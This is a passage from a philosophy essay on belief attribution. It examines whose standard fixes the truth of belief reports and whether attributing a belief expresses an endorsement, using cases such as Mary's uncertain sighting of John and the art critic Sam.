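where the researchers chose *a* and *b* to fit the participants' rankings. Suppose the player has just opened box 2 and found it empty. She is certain to believe that it is empty, so *N* = 1. The first bracket is then zero, and so is the whole score. This fits the way people talk. If she is walking towards box 1, we would explain this by saying that she thinks there is a key in it, not that she thinks box 2 is empty, even though we can be surer of the second belief.

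Causal relevance matched the participants' rankings well, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.36 for accuracy alone, 0.43 for informativity alone, and 0.68 for the two together. The researchers chose only plausible statements, so accuracy had less chance to make a difference. They also told participants to think about which statements felt most natural when they saw the player's actions, which may have encouraged participants to look for causes.

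The player in these puzzles never says anything, so the study doesn't test how people weigh speech against conduct. But if people choose which beliefs to mention in the same way in everyday life, someone who has just watched Juliet grade essays will mention a belief that explains the grades, and someone who has just heard her in a debate will mention one that explains her arguments. They could both know everything about her and still choose different beliefs, because they want to explain different things.

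### What ordinary usage can settle

Philosophers often claim that something is obvious to anyone who understands the word "belief", and surveys can show that it isn't. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's results make it hard to maintain that everyone finds it obvious that knowledge requires belief. Someone who says that delusions are plainly not beliefs in the ordinary sense now has to explain why so many people say Don believes that his wife is an impostor.

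Surveys are a poor way to find out whether people recognise in-between belief. Someone who thinks Juliet sort of believes in equality has to pick yes or no if those are the only options. On a seven-point scale, that person might choose the middle, but so might someone who thinks there is a definite answer and doesn't know what it is.

How much we can learn about belief from how people use the word depends on what belief is. If beliefs are stored representations, Don has either stored the information that his wife is an impostor or he hasn't, and we couldn't find out which by surveying people who have read a paragraph about him. If to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it, people's judgements are more relevant, but we would still have to decide which of them are apt. Rose and colleagues say that their results concern the ordinary concept, and that philosophers may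 have good reasons to revise it and psychologists may study delusions without using it.

The surveys are useful for the four-step argument mainly as evidence that people weigh speech and conduct differently in different cases, but they don't show why. A participant who says the professor doesn't believe her students are equally capable may think that how a teacher treats her students matters more than what she says about them. Or he may be using "believe" only to predict that she will keep treating them unfairly.

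## Whose perspective fixes the standard

People who disagree about whether the biased professor believes her students are equally capable may be applying different standards to the same facts. If so, is one standard right, and whose circumstances or purposes make it right? The possible answers are easiest to compare in a case where only the stakes differ, such as the one Pérez-Navarro and colleagues describe in *Not Expressivist Enough*.

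Mary sees someone leaving the bank at 5 pm. She sees him only from a distance and from behind, but she is fairly confident that he is John. Later, Tom wants to go for a drink with John and wonders whether he is back from his holiday abroad. Mary says that he is, since she saw him leaving the bank. Tom takes it that she believes John left the bank at 5 pm. Neither of them knows that someone has robbed the bank, or that the main suspect is the person who left at that time. When Inspector Sophie questions her, Mary won't identify the man as John, because she isn't sure enough to risk sending an innocent man to jail. Sophie concludes that Mary doesn't believe it was John.

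Let's say that Mary's credence is 0.9 throughout, and that Tom and Sophie both know this. Let's also say that while Sophie is writing her conclusion in her notebook, Tom is in a pub across town telling a friend what Mary believes. Philosophers have given four kinds of answer about whose perspective matters, and they lead to different verdicts:

| Whose perspective fixes the standard | Tom: "Mary believes it was John" | Sophie: "Mary doesn't believe it was John" |
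|---|---|---|
| The subject's | False | True |
| The speaker's | True | True |
| That of whoever assesses the report | True for Tom, false for Sophie | False for Tom, true for Sophie |
| Nobody's | True or false, depending on where the one fixed standard lies | The opposite |

### The subject's own situation

Weatherson thinks the choices that matter are the ones Mary faces. When she talked to Tom, she did what she would have done if she had taken it as given that the man was John. In the interview she doesn't, because if she took that as given, she would name him. So she believed it earlier but no longer does, and what Tom says in the pub is false, although he was right that afternoon.

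This answer fits the idea that a report about Mary should depend on Mary. It is hard to see how Tom's wish for a drink could affect what she believes. But the answer would also undermine the third step of the four-step argument, at least for cases like this one, because Mary's interests are facts about her. Facts about the subject would then determine which settings are relevant, and the attributor would play no part.

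A problem arises when Mary's stakes differ from Sophie's. Suppose a constable tells Sophie what Mary said to Tom and how poor a view she had, before anyone has told Mary about the robbery. Mary is at home, and only Tom's evening depends on her being right. Sophie says, "She doesn't really believe it was John. She only saw his back." On Weatherson's account Sophie is wrong, because Mary's own stakes are still low. But Sophie needs to know whether Mary would stand by her remark in an interview, and Mary wouldn't.

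Pérez-Navarro and colleagues therefore suggest we could keep Weatherson's test but let the attributor's concerns determine which choices are relevant. They add that the case doesn't depend on his test. If believing something means being disposed to treat it as true in one's reasoning, that disposition may also disappear when mistakes would have serious consequences, so a person could have it by Tom's standard but not by Sophie's.

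Weatherson could reply that Sophie has asked the wrong question. She wants to know what Mary *would* believe if Mary knew about the robbery, and his account answers that correctly. This defence seems reasonable, although it means that inspectors will often have to talk about what witnesses would believe rather than what they do believe.

### The speaker's context

Contextualists about belief reports think that Tom and Sophie are both right, because the standard for "believes" differs between their conversations. They borrow the idea from the theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical version, in which the standard for "knows" rises with the attributor's practical stake or with the prominence of sceptical doubts. If "believes" works similarly, Tom means roughly that Mary is confident enough for planning an evening, and Sophie means that Mary isn't confident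 enough for accusing someone of robbery.

Clarke accepts a contextualist reading of belief reports, but on the view he set out in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013), Mary's credence varies with the context too. It is 1 in Tom's context, because he isn't considering the possibility that the man was a stranger with John's build, and lower in Sophie's, because she is. As Pérez-Navarro and colleagues point out, Tom and Sophie could still agree about everything Mary is disposed to say, do and feel.

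The most familiar objection is that Tom and Sophie seem to disagree, and contextualists have to say that they don't. Contextualists also have trouble explaining how we report what other people have said. Suppose Sophie phones Tom and then tells a colleague, "Tom says Mary believes it was John." Her report sounds plainly true. But if "believes" means "is confident enough for a police inquiry" when Sophie uses it, she has credited Tom with a claim he never made. A contextualist could answer that Sophie is half quoting him, as a father might when he reports that his toddler says the garden is huge. People do talk like that, but they usually know when they are doing it, and Sophie would probably be surprised to hear that she and Tom meant different things.

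### The assessor's standpoint

John MacFarlane's 2014 book *Assessment Sensitivity* develops a form of relativism that avoids this problem. If we apply his model to belief reports, Tom and Sophie mean the same thing by "believes" and contradict each other, but each remark is true or false only relative to the standard of the person assessing it. That person may be a third party, or the speaker at a later time.

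The model differs from contextualism on when a speaker should take back an earlier remark. Suppose Tom hears about the robbery and starts to worry that the police will arrest the wrong man. Contextualists say he can stand by his earlier remark, because it was true by the standard of the conversation he was in. A relativist of MacFarlane's kind says he should now judge it false and withdraw it.

He might say, "She thought it was John, but she can't have been certain," but it would be strange for him to say, "I was wrong, Mary never believed it was John." With knowledge, we would expect him to say, "I said she knew, but she didn't." So the relativist model looks less promising for "believes" than for "knows", although this rests on an impression of what sounds natural, which a good survey could overturn.

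### One standard for everyone

According to invariantists, the correct answer about Mary doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and whoever gives a different answer is mistaken about what it takes to have a belief. They disagree about which answer is correct. If "believes" is as undemanding as Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre think, Tom is right. He is also right if belief is a default disposition to rely on a claim, as Ross and Schroeder propose, because Mary can set her default aside in an interview without losing it. If belief requires certainty, Sophie is right, but then people have very few beliefs. An invariantist could even say that Mary is in between believing and not believing, as long as that is true no matter who is asking.

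Pérez-Navarro and colleagues object that invariantists can't capture the intuition that neither attribution is the correct one. That intuition is fairly weak in Mary's case. Sophie could have written, "Mary thinks it was John but isn't sure enough to identify him", and Tom would have agreed. The note she did write could mislead a prosecutor into supposing that Mary thinks it was someone else. A modest fixed standard, together with ordinary words for being more or less sure, seems to give Sophie and Tom what they need.

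Hawthorne and his colleagues would add that if Sophie has a stricter notion in mind, it isn't what "belief" ordinarily means. In a passage Clarke quotes, they call such a notion a "theoretical posit". But Sophie isn't a theorist, and if inspectors, doctors and employers regularly use the word strictly when a lot depends on it, the strict use is ordinary too.

Daniel is a harder case for invariantists. He is completely sure that the working poor deserve equal respect, but he still condescends to the busser. We can't settle whether he believes they deserve it by reporting his degree of confidence more precisely. An invariantist has to say how much his behavior counts against his conviction, and then explain why that weighting is correct for everyone.

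### Norms that bind every interpreter

Interpretivists start from the practice of interpreting people. On their view, to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it, so they need to say which interpretations are apt. Davidson and Dennett appealed to norms that they thought applied to every interpreter, so that they wouldn't have to choose between Tom's perspective and Sophie's.

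Davidson's norm was the principle of charity. As Curry explains it, what a person believes is fixed by the interpretation that makes them most intelligible as a rational agent. Davidson thought interpreters could find this interpretation by comparing how they react to a shared world, a process he called triangulation. On this view, when interpreters disagree about what somebody believes, at least one of them must lack evidence or be reasoning badly. He allowed that they might use different schemes of description, but only as we can give the freezing point of water as 32 °F or 0 °C.

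A charitable interpreter would say that Mary thinks it was very probably John, because that makes sense of both conversations. If she were certain, it would make no sense for her to keep quiet for fear of naming the wrong man, and if she had no opinion, she would have had no business telling Tom that John was home. But Tom and Sophie already agreed that she thought it very probable, and charity doesn't settle whether a person in that state of mind believes it was John.

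Dennett's intentional stance has the same limitation. For him, the right interpretation is the one that predicts the most behaviour in the most useful way. He assumed that people are broadly rational because evolution designed the stance for predicting rational creatures. Anyone who knows Mary's credence and her stakes can already predict what she will say to Tom and to Sophie. Adding that she does or doesn't believe it won't improve the prediction. If we could say only whether she believes it, "believes" would be more useful to Tom and "doesn't believe" to Sophie. Dennett expected conflicts between equally good interpretations to make almost no practical difference.

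More recently, Bruno Mölder has proposed that a community's standards determine whether a belief attribution is correct. On his view, an attribution is correct if it fits the evidence and competent members of the community would have no warranted objection to it. Curry complains that Mölder doesn't say which community he means. Tom's friends in the pub and Sophie's colleagues at the station might object to different things.

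### Belief relative to actual attributors

Curry concludes that no single norm governs all interpretation. We attribute beliefs to people to predict and explain what they do, but also to judge them, influence them and manage how they look to others. He also cites evidence that people from different cultures learn to think about beliefs differently, and that people tend to have more nuanced models of members of their own group. Shannon Spaulding argues that even reasonable people with the same evidence often disagree about what someone has in mind, partly because they have different social backgrounds and goals.

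Curry thinks that what a person believes can vary between attributors, whether interpretivists drop norms from their account of belief or let the norms vary. He prefers to drop the norms and say that an attribution is true if the person's dispositions fit the model of the belief that the attributor actually uses.

Curry's main example is a Catholic parishioner who says in bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". She goes to mass every Sunday, recites the creed, and never misses a parish barbecue. Her deacon thinks she doesn't believe in the resurrection and needs persuading. Her priest, who considers taking part in the life of the Church the surest sign of belief, thinks she does believe and needs support. The deacon and the priest agree about everything she thinks, feels and does. Curry says she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model but not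 relative to the deacon's, much as a raspberry may be a dull red for him and a brighter colour for a black bear.

If Tom's model of believing gives most weight to what Mary would tell a friend, and Sophie's to what Mary would say in a witness statement, both of them are right about her. Either could still be wrong by their own standard, as Tom would be if Mary had been joking when she said she had seen John.

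Curry explicitly distinguishes his relativism from MacFarlane's. If the deacon comes to share the priest's way of thinking, he will then be right to say that the parishioner believes. But he was also right earlier when he said she didn't, so he has nothing to take back. In this respect Curry's view is more like contextualism.

The evidence of variety supports only part of Curry's argument. It suggests that people use different models of belief, but people also have different ideas about what causes colds, and not all of those are correct. Curry also needs to show that nothing makes one model of belief the right one. He argues that the norms Davidson, Dennett and Mölder offer could determine which models we ought to use, but don't determine which ones we do use. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations will deny that the attributor's model matters. Curry partly agrees, since he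 separates the "attitudes of belief" that we attribute in everyday life from the "cognitive states of belief" that some psychologists look for, and he grants that there is a single fact about whether the parishioner has such a cognitive state.

### Do beliefs depend on being interpreted?

In a 2023 reply to Curry, Krzysztof Posłajko grants that this version of interpretivism solves an old problem. Earlier versions implied that someone believes *p* if a suitable interpreter would judge that they do. If the interpreter has to be ideal, the theory has little to do with real people like Tom, but if any ordinary interpreter will do, Tom can never be wrong. Curry's version avoids both results because Tom can misjudge whether Mary fits his model.

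Posłajko objects that Curry never explains what it means for interpretation to "constitute" beliefs. That interpretation constitutes beliefs doesn't follow from the claim that the truth of belief reports is relative to the interpreter. MacFarlane, for instance, treats some statements about the future as true or false only relative to the time at which someone assesses them. Even if "It will rain tomorrow" works like this, the rain doesn't depend on anybody's assessment. Posłajko thinks a plain dispositionalist can say everything worth saying about the parishioner with less metaphysics. On this account, the parishioner has certain dispositions, it is neither true nor false that she believes, and the priest and the deacon are each justified in using their own models.

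Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, answers that beliefs could not exist without interpreters' models. A dispositionalist has to say which of a person's many dispositions make up a given belief. Curry thinks only our models group them, unless we appeal to an underlying state, which would mean giving up dispositionalism. He compares belief with nutrition. A peach that no creature could digest would contain the same chemicals, but there would be no reason to call them nutrients.

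*How Beliefs are like Colors* (Curry 2021) uses the same comparison to help explain how something can be relative without being imaginary. Wood is nutritious for termites but not for humans, and these two facts don't conflict.

A constellation may be a better comparison than a peach. The stars of the Plough would be where they are even if nobody had grouped them, and it isn't clear that there is anything more to discover about whether the Plough would then exist. The same might be true of Mary's dispositions in a world without attributors. In our world, Curry and Posłajko can agree that Tom and Sophie may be picking out different patterns among those dispositions, and this is the part of Curry's view that bears on whether Tom or Sophie is right.

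### Are such beliefs real?

Posłajko went further in his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs*, arguing that beliefs exist and we often attribute them truly, but they aren't real. By "real" he meant that the members of a category objectively resemble each other, help explain what happens, and can themselves be explained by something more fundamental. In a later exchange about the book, he and Curry discussed whether beliefs could meet this standard as products of our social practices.

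Posłajko worried that the practice of attributing beliefs, rather than beliefs themselves, might explain everything that beliefs are supposed to explain. Accusations of witchcraft, for example, had terrible effects although there were no witches. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, replies that belief attributions, unlike accusations of witchcraft, are often true, and that it matters whether they are. In his example, Alicja wants to bet on whether her friends Jan and Lena will back Poland's football team, and she will probably lose her money if she is wrong about what they believe. Curry also points out that poisons are real, although they share no chemical structure and are grouped by their effects on living things.

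Posłajko responds in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* that a category can apply truly to people without telling us much about them. Many people really are heads of state, but some are figureheads and others are near-dictators, and there seem to be no interesting generalisations about all of them. He thinks the same is true of people who share a belief. One person who believes that the sea is cold refuses to swim, while another, who likes cold water, jumps in. He admits that he hasn't shown that beliefs can't be a real social category, and says that Curry hasn't shown that they are.

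The example of the swimmers supports Posłajko's view less than he suggests. We can predict little from a belief alone but a good deal from a belief and a desire together, as with Ana and the bakery. We can't predict much about what Mary will say to a stranger from her belief about John, but we can predict more once we know who the stranger is and what Mary fears. Both philosophers accept that "Mary believes it was John" can be true, so whichever of them is right about reality, we still have to ask which standard makes it true.

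### Does Mary have the last word?

We might expect Mary to settle the matter herself, since many philosophers have thought that people have special authority over what they believe. One reason is that we don't usually find out what we believe by watching ourselves. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about world affairs. Philosophers call this the transparency of self-ascription, because you seem to look through the question about your mind to a question about the world.

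If Sophie asks Mary whether she believes it was John, Mary will think about the man's coat and the way he walked. But she also has to decide how much doubt she can ignore before saying yes, and she may ignore more when Tom asks than when Sophie does. Transparency explains how Mary can answer without studying her own behaviour, but her answer can still depend on who is asking.

Richard Moran explains the authority differently. On his view, someone who says what she believes both reports on herself and commits herself to thinking and acting in a certain way. This fits Mary's caution, since she doesn't want to commit herself to John's guilt. But it gives a speaker less authority over commitments she makes and doesn't keep. Daniel commits himself to equal respect whenever he argues with his uncle, and his grandmother can reasonably wait to see what he does.

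Curry is sceptical of strong claims to authority. He grants that introspection gives people evidence that others lack, from the passing thoughts and feelings that go with their beliefs. But he agrees with Peter Carruthers that there is no good evidence that they have direct access to the beliefs themselves. On this view, Mary has evidence that Sophie lacks, but has to interpret it much as Sophie would. Curry also cites research on people's blind spots about themselves, including a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about why they judge as they do, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about what they judge, since the shoppers presumably did think that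 the pair they chose was the best.

Self-deception is a more direct challenge. Dennett imagined scientists reading the judgements in the brain of Sam, an art critic, and finding that his last thought was that he had fathered a great artist. Dennett argued that they still wouldn't know whether Sam believed it, because the judgement might itself be part of the self-deception. We may have to weigh even a sincere inner judgement against the rest of a person's life.

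For someone like Mary, with no motive to deceive herself and no conduct that conflicts with what she says, we should normally accept her account of how sure she is. But even if she knows better than anyone that she is about 90 per cent sure, that gives her no special insight into whether 90 per cent meets the standard for believing. On Curry's view, the parishioner's own model gives a third answer alongside the priest's and the deacon's. That model may well be the most finely tuned of the three, but this doesn't make the other answers false. They would be false only on a theory that gives people nearly infallible access to their own beliefs.

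### What does decide, and what should

Whose perspective fixes the truth of a belief report is a different question from whose perspective should fix it, though the two are easy to confuse. The first is about what reports mean and what beliefs are. Evidence about it includes whether Tom would take back his remark and whether Sophie can repeat his words without changing their meaning. The second is about which standard would serve us best, and we can't answer it without saying what we want to use belief reports for.

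Suppose Sophie's police force introduces a rule that officers may write "the witness believes" only if the witness would sign a statement saying so. This might be an excellent rule, since a careless phrase in a file can help to convict someone. Officers who followed it would be using a strict standard, but the rule wouldn't show that Tom was wrong about Mary, or that "believes" had been a strict word all along. And learning that "believes" is undemanding in ordinary English wouldn't give the police a reason to be satisfied with it.

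Curry thinks earlier interpretivists conflated the two questions. Davidson, Dennett and Mölder each held that what a person believes depends on how interpreters ought to interpret them. For Curry, the truth of an attribution depends on the model the attributor actually uses, and whether they ought to use a different one is a practical matter. The deacon might do more good if he thought about belief as the priest does, which would give him a reason to change. Similarly, Curry might find more raspberries if they looked brighter to him, but that doesn't make them any brighter.

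Not everyone can separate the questions so neatly. If Davidson was right that an attribution is correct only when it is the one a charitable interpreter ought to make, then we can't say what Mary believes without taking a view about how people ought to interpret her. Invariantists and followers of Weatherson can separate them more easily. They can say that Tom's report is true, or that it is false, and add that Sophie would still be foolish to rely on the word "believes" when she could ask Mary how sure she is.

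## Whether attributing a belief expresses an evaluation

Tom and Sophie may each be applying a standard when they say whether Mary believes it was John. But a referee can apply a rule she thinks is silly, so applying a standard isn't the same as taking a view about what matters. Expressivists about belief reports claim that Tom and Sophie also endorse the standards they apply, and express this endorsement when they say what Mary believes. The last step of the four-step argument depends on a claim of this kind.

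Philosophers also call belief "evaluative" or "normative" for reasons unrelated to endorsing a standard. Davidson and Dennett, for example, thought that norms of rationality help determine what a person believes. But we can report what some norms imply without endorsing them, as a parent with no interest in chess can tell a child that bishops don't move that way. Brown (2021) bases a theory of moral belief in *Interpretative expressivism* on the idea that norms of rationality make a state a belief, but prefers to treat the "ought" in those norms as descriptive.

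Moral opinions may also influence which beliefs we attribute to people, but this is a claim about what causes the attributions, not about what they mean. We may also have practical reasons for using one concept of belief rather than another. The French revolutionaries adopted the metre because they thought everyone would benefit from it, but a carpenter who says a table is two metres long isn't endorsing their reform.

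### How expressivists explain disputes about knowledge

Expressivism began in ethics. In the 1930s, A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson argued that when people call an action wrong, they express an emotion or a desire rather than describe a fact. Matthew Chrisman (2007) and Hartry Field (2009) later applied the idea to knowledge.

Suppose Omar, a night porter, locked the back door at ten. At midnight a colleague says Omar knows the door is locked. A security consultant says he doesn't, because somebody with a key could have opened it since. They agree about what Omar did and what he remembers. If "knows" has a looser meaning for the colleague than for the consultant, they should stop disagreeing once they explain what they mean. Expressivists think people sometimes keep arguing about whether Omar knows even after that.

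In Chrisman's model, someone who says "S knows that *p*" expresses two attitudes together:

- the belief that certain norms entitle S to her true belief that *p*
- acceptance of those norms

The colleague and the consultant can agree about what Omar is entitled to believe under each set of norms but still accept different norms, which Chrisman thinks is why they keep arguing. People can be at odds in this way without having conflicting beliefs. For example, two friends may agree that football is dangerous, but one wants to play and the other wants him to stay at home.

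Chrisman and Field both regard the first of these attitudes as an ordinary factual belief. Field compares it to a claim about what a policy requires. Whether a particular policy requires a country to withdraw its troops within a month is a factual question, even though whether the country ought to do so is a normative one.

*Not Expressivist Enough* challenges this division. The supposedly factual belief is about S's true belief that *p*, so anyone who holds it already attributes a belief to S. If people can keep disagreeing about whether S believes *p* in the same way they can about whether S knows it, expressivists should treat attributing a belief as partly an endorsement too. This argument gives expressivists about knowledge a reason to extend their view, but no reason to adopt expressivism in the first place. Someone who prefers contextualism about "knows" could reasonably prefer it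 about "believes".

### The argument from persistent disagreement

In outline, the argument for expressivism about belief reports is:

1. Two people can agree on all the relevant facts about a subject and still disagree about whether the subject believes *p*.
2. Their disagreement can continue after both have said which standard they are applying.
3. No further fact makes one of them right and the other wrong.
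4. If each were only describing how the subject does by some standard, as contextualists think, the disagreement would end once they had stated their standards.
5. If each also endorses a standard, their endorsements conflict, which explains why the disagreement continues.

Therefore, attributing a belief partly expresses an endorsement of a standard.

The main example is Sam, an art critic who promotes his son's paintings. Dennett introduced Sam in 1978 and offered two explanations of his behavior, which Fernández Castro (2021) quotes in *Factualism and Anti-descriptivism*. Either Sam thinks the paintings are no good and promotes them out of love and loyalty, or his love has blinded him to their faults and he really believes they are good. These are rival accounts of Sam's state of mind, and we could look for evidence to decide between them. For example, if he tells his wife that the paintings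 embarrass him, the first explanation is better.

For the example to support the first premise, the two observers must agree about all such evidence. Suppose they both know that Sam is sincere when he praises the paintings. They also know that a gallery once hung one of them without a label, and that Sam dismissed it as clumsy but saw merit in it when he learned that his son had painted it. One observer says Sam doesn't believe the paintings are good, since he wouldn't need a label if he did. The other says Sam does believe it, because he loves his son.

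According to the expressivist model, the first observer believes that, by a standard of coherent behaviour, Sam doesn't count as believing it, and she accepts that standard. The second believes that Sam does count as believing it by a standard of sincerity, and accepts that standard. Each can agree with the other about what the other's standard implies, and they can still ask whether Sam believes it.

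Fernández Castro adds a more extreme variation. Suppose we could write the judgement "My son's paintings are great" directly into Sam's brain, and this caused him to promote them. One observer might say we now know what Sam believes, because we know what caused his action. The other might point out that the judgement doesn't fit anything else Sam did, before or afterwards. Fernández Castro doubts that any fact about Sam would decide between them.

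Fernández Castro compares the dispute about Sam with two others. If one person says that the earth is flat and another says it isn't, the facts settle the matter. But two people could agree on all the facts about waterboarding and still disagree about whether it is wrong. If one cited the Human Rights Declaration and the other cited the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments, they might agree about what each document implied and still disagree about waterboarding. He thinks the dispute about Sam is more like the one about waterboarding.

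Pérez-Navarro and colleagues also discuss Cotard's delusion, in which people say they are dead or have lost their souls. One patient said she smelled of rotting flesh and asked to go to a morgue to be with other dead people. Some psychologists say she believed she was dead, because she firmly said so and her request fitted what she said. Others deny this because evidence didn't change her claim and it fitted badly with most of her other behaviour. Both groups may accept the same clinical description of her.

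The other example is Louise, who sincerely expresses tolerant views but keeps making xenophobic jokes. Two of her friends agree that the jokes are offensive and that she has to stop. One has been reading about how small slights contribute to inequality and says Louise believes foreigners are mean. The other thinks her considered opinions are her real ones and that the jokes are a thoughtless habit.

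### Other reasons why people might keep arguing

Perhaps Louise's two friends are attributing different mental states to her. Gendler's notion of alief applies to people who are reluctant to drink from a new, sterilised bedpan although they know it is clean. If one friend were attributing an alief and the other a belief, both could be right. Pérez-Navarro and colleagues reply that Louise's xenophobia may affect much more than a few reflexes, guiding her conduct generally and combining with her other opinions when she reasons.

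We could instead distinguish many kinds of belief and say that each observer is attributing a different one. The paper objects that this form of contextualism would turn a real disagreement into an apparent one, but admits that the force of the objection depends on how well contextualists can deal with disagreements in general.

Contextualists may not have much left to explain. Once Louise's friends have agreed that her tolerant opinions are sincere and that she still treats foreigners with suspicion, they might both feel they have nothing more to say. The evidence that they would keep disagreeing comes from imagined conversations, and we can just as easily imagine the conversation ending there.

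If it does continue, the friends may be arguing about how to use the word "believes". David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can genuinely disagree in this way even when what they literally say is compatible. For example, two neighbours might argue about whether a large shed on wheels is a building. They agree about its size, wheels and contents. But if it is a building, its owner needs planning permission, so what the word covers matters to them both. They can have this argument without talking about the word itself, just by saying "It's a building" and "No, it isn't".

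This explanation is a serious problem for the fourth premise. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, a contextualist can accept that Louise's friends continue to disagree, but say they now disagree about which standard to use. Pérez-Navarro and colleagues set such disputes aside and insist that people sometimes go on disagreeing about the subject herself. But the neighbours also seem to be talking only about the shed, so we need a way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart. Osorio and Villanueva argue that contextualists can't account for certain evaluative disagreements without accepting some of expressivism's assumptions. Their argument concerns evaluative language in general, so we would have to show that "believes" is evaluative before applying it to Louise.

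A contextualist who gives this explanation still has to admit that Louise's friends are evaluating something, because they are trying to decide which use of "believes" is better and will presumably mention what they care about. So choosing a standard may involve an evaluation even if the sentence "Louise believes that foreigners are mean" merely describes her. This would be enough for a weaker version of the fourth step in the four-step argument.

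Another possibility is that one of the observers is just wrong. Two doctors can agree about every symptom and test result and still disagree about whether a patient has lupus. Even after they had explained their diagnostic criteria, one could say, "By your criteria he has lupus, but does he really have it?" The question stays open because both are trying to identify a disease, and either set of criteria could be a poor guide to it. We wouldn't conclude that the doctors were expressing endorsements.

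Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say the same about Sam. If beliefs are stored representations, then it is a fact about Sam whether he has stored a representation that the paintings are good, in the way that makes it a belief. Two observers who disagree about this haven't agreed on all the facts. They might agree about every neuron in his brain but still disagree about what those neurons represent. So a representationalist can reject the third premise, and will say that the first is plausible only if we leave out the fact about what Sam has stored. A dispositionalist is in a weaker position to say this, because the observers already agree about how Sam would respond in every situation.

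A dispositionalist can say that neither observer is right, because Sam is in between believing and not believing. Similarly, two people who agree exactly how much hair a man has can disagree about whether he is bald. We don't need to suppose that they are endorsing anything, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. If the man is applying for a part that calls for a bald actor, they may argue for a long time. Vagueness explains why no fact settles the dispute, and the actor's interest in getting the part explains why people persist. Expressivists better explain why the observers choose opposite sides so confidently, when each could have called Sam a borderline case.

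Another difficulty is that people can accept different standards and still agree about what someone believes. Suppose a third observer says that Sam believes the paintings are good, on the grounds that he has spent his savings on them. She thinks that what people do with their money matters more than what they say. She agrees about Sam's belief with the observer who relies on his sincerity, but they accept different standards, so their endorsements conflict just as much as those of the original two. Disagreeing about a belief must therefore involve more than a conflict between general standards. Expressivists could answer that each attributor also expresses an attitude towards treating Sam, on this occasion, as someone who believes the paintings are good. The two who say he believes it share this attitude, and the one who denies it has the opposite one. That seems a natural improvement, but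 it goes beyond the model that Chrisman proposed for knowledge.

### Using a standard without caring about it

An attributor may endorse a standard only because it predicts accurately. An insurance company may find that drivers' stated beliefs about speeding are a poor guide to how they drive, and decide to go by their past behaviour instead. Its analysts can then report what drivers "really believe" without having any view about whether conduct matters more than sincerity.

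An expressivist can reply that the analysts have already chosen to predict accidents. A standard that was useless for this might be excellent for predicting how the same drivers would vote on speed limits. No standard is the most accurate for every purpose, so we can use accuracy to choose between standards only after we have chosen which parts of a person's life to predict.

This shows that attributors have purposes, but not that they endorse them. The campaign organiser who wants someone to defend a higher minimum wage on the radio can say that Daniel believes in equal respect, because he will argue for it convincingly, and still think that how he treats a busser matters far more than anything he says on the radio. She uses a standard of sincerity because it suits her job. If saying that Daniel believes in equal respect expressed a view about what matters most, she would be contradicting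 herself, and she doesn't seem to be.

Perhaps she endorses the standard only for choosing radio guests. This restriction makes expressivism more plausible but less able to explain disagreements. Daniel's grandmother endorses a different standard for deciding what kind of man he is, and people can endorse different standards for different purposes without conflict. Their endorsements conflict only if they share a purpose or disagree about which purpose should come first. The endorsements of Louise's friends may well conflict, since both friends want to know what sort of person she is.

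Expressivism may therefore be true of some belief reports and not others. In *On Linguistic Evidence for Expressivism*, Soria Ruiz and Stojanovic argue that many adjectives with factual meanings, such as "powerful", also have expressive uses. They consider whether a remark guides action and what evidence a speaker needs to make it. If "believes" is similar, a neighbour who says that Ana believes the bakery closes at noon is describing her, while one of Louise's friends may be telling the other how to regard Louise.

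### Explaining belief reports by what speakers believe

Expressivists usually explain the meaning of a sentence by saying what state of mind a speaker uses it to express. This is harder to do with "believes" than with "wrong", because the explanation itself attributes a belief. When the first observer says that Sam doesn't believe the paintings are good, we explain what she means by saying that she *believes* he falls short of a certain standard. If expressivism is right, we have then also endorsed a standard for deciding what she believes, and to explain our own remark we would need to attribute a belief to ourselves.

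Philosophers disagree about whether this circle is harmful. In 2015 Teemu Toppinen argued that expressivists could give an expressivist account of their own theory, and Posłajko replied to him in 2021. Brown says that expressivists may need such an account if attitude reports are normative, which Allan Gibbard thinks they are and Simon Blackburn denies.

We can legitimately use a word to explain how we use it. A grammar of English can be written in English, and a reader who knows some English can learn from it. The circle is more of a problem for someone who hopes expressivism will make belief less mysterious. Expressivism about ethics was attractive because it replaced the puzzling question of what kind of fact wrongness is with a question about people's attitudes, which most philosophers took to be ordinary psychological facts. Expressivists about belief reports can't do the same, because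 they are trying to explain attitudes themselves.

Köhler (2017) addresses a related problem in *Expressivism, Belief, and All That*. Expressivists who say that moral judgements are beliefs have to explain what it is to believe that stealing is wrong without supposing that "stealing is wrong" represents a moral fact. Köhler combines the view that words get their meaning from their role in thought with an account of "that" clauses based on Wilfrid Sellars's work. This might help expressivists say what makes a belief a belief about stealing, but the observers of Sam already agree on what he would be believing. They disagree about whether he believes it.

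Expressivists might avoid the circle by explaining belief reports in terms of the inferences they allow. Gilbert Ryle compared such statements to season tickets that entitle their holders to move from one assertion to another. Someone who accepts that Sara believes Riga is the capital of Latvia can infer that she will book a flight to Riga if she wants to visit the capital. Chrisman himself moved in this direction after proposing his model of knowledge, as the title of his 2010 paper, *From epistemic expressivism to epistemic inferentialism*, indicates. In Sam's case, though, this approach brings back the original dispute, because one observer thinks that "Sam believes the paintings are good" lets us infer that he would admire them without a label, and the other thinks it doesn't.

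Belief reports also occur inside longer sentences. Consider this argument:

1. If Sam believes the paintings are good, he will refuse to sell them cheaply.
2. Sam believes the paintings are good.

Therefore, he will refuse to sell them cheaply.

Someone can accept the first premise without attributing the belief to Sam. So if "Sam believes the paintings are good" gets its meaning from the attitude people express by asserting it, the words seem to mean something different in each premise, which would make the argument invalid. This is the Frege–Geach problem, which also affects expressivism about ethics.

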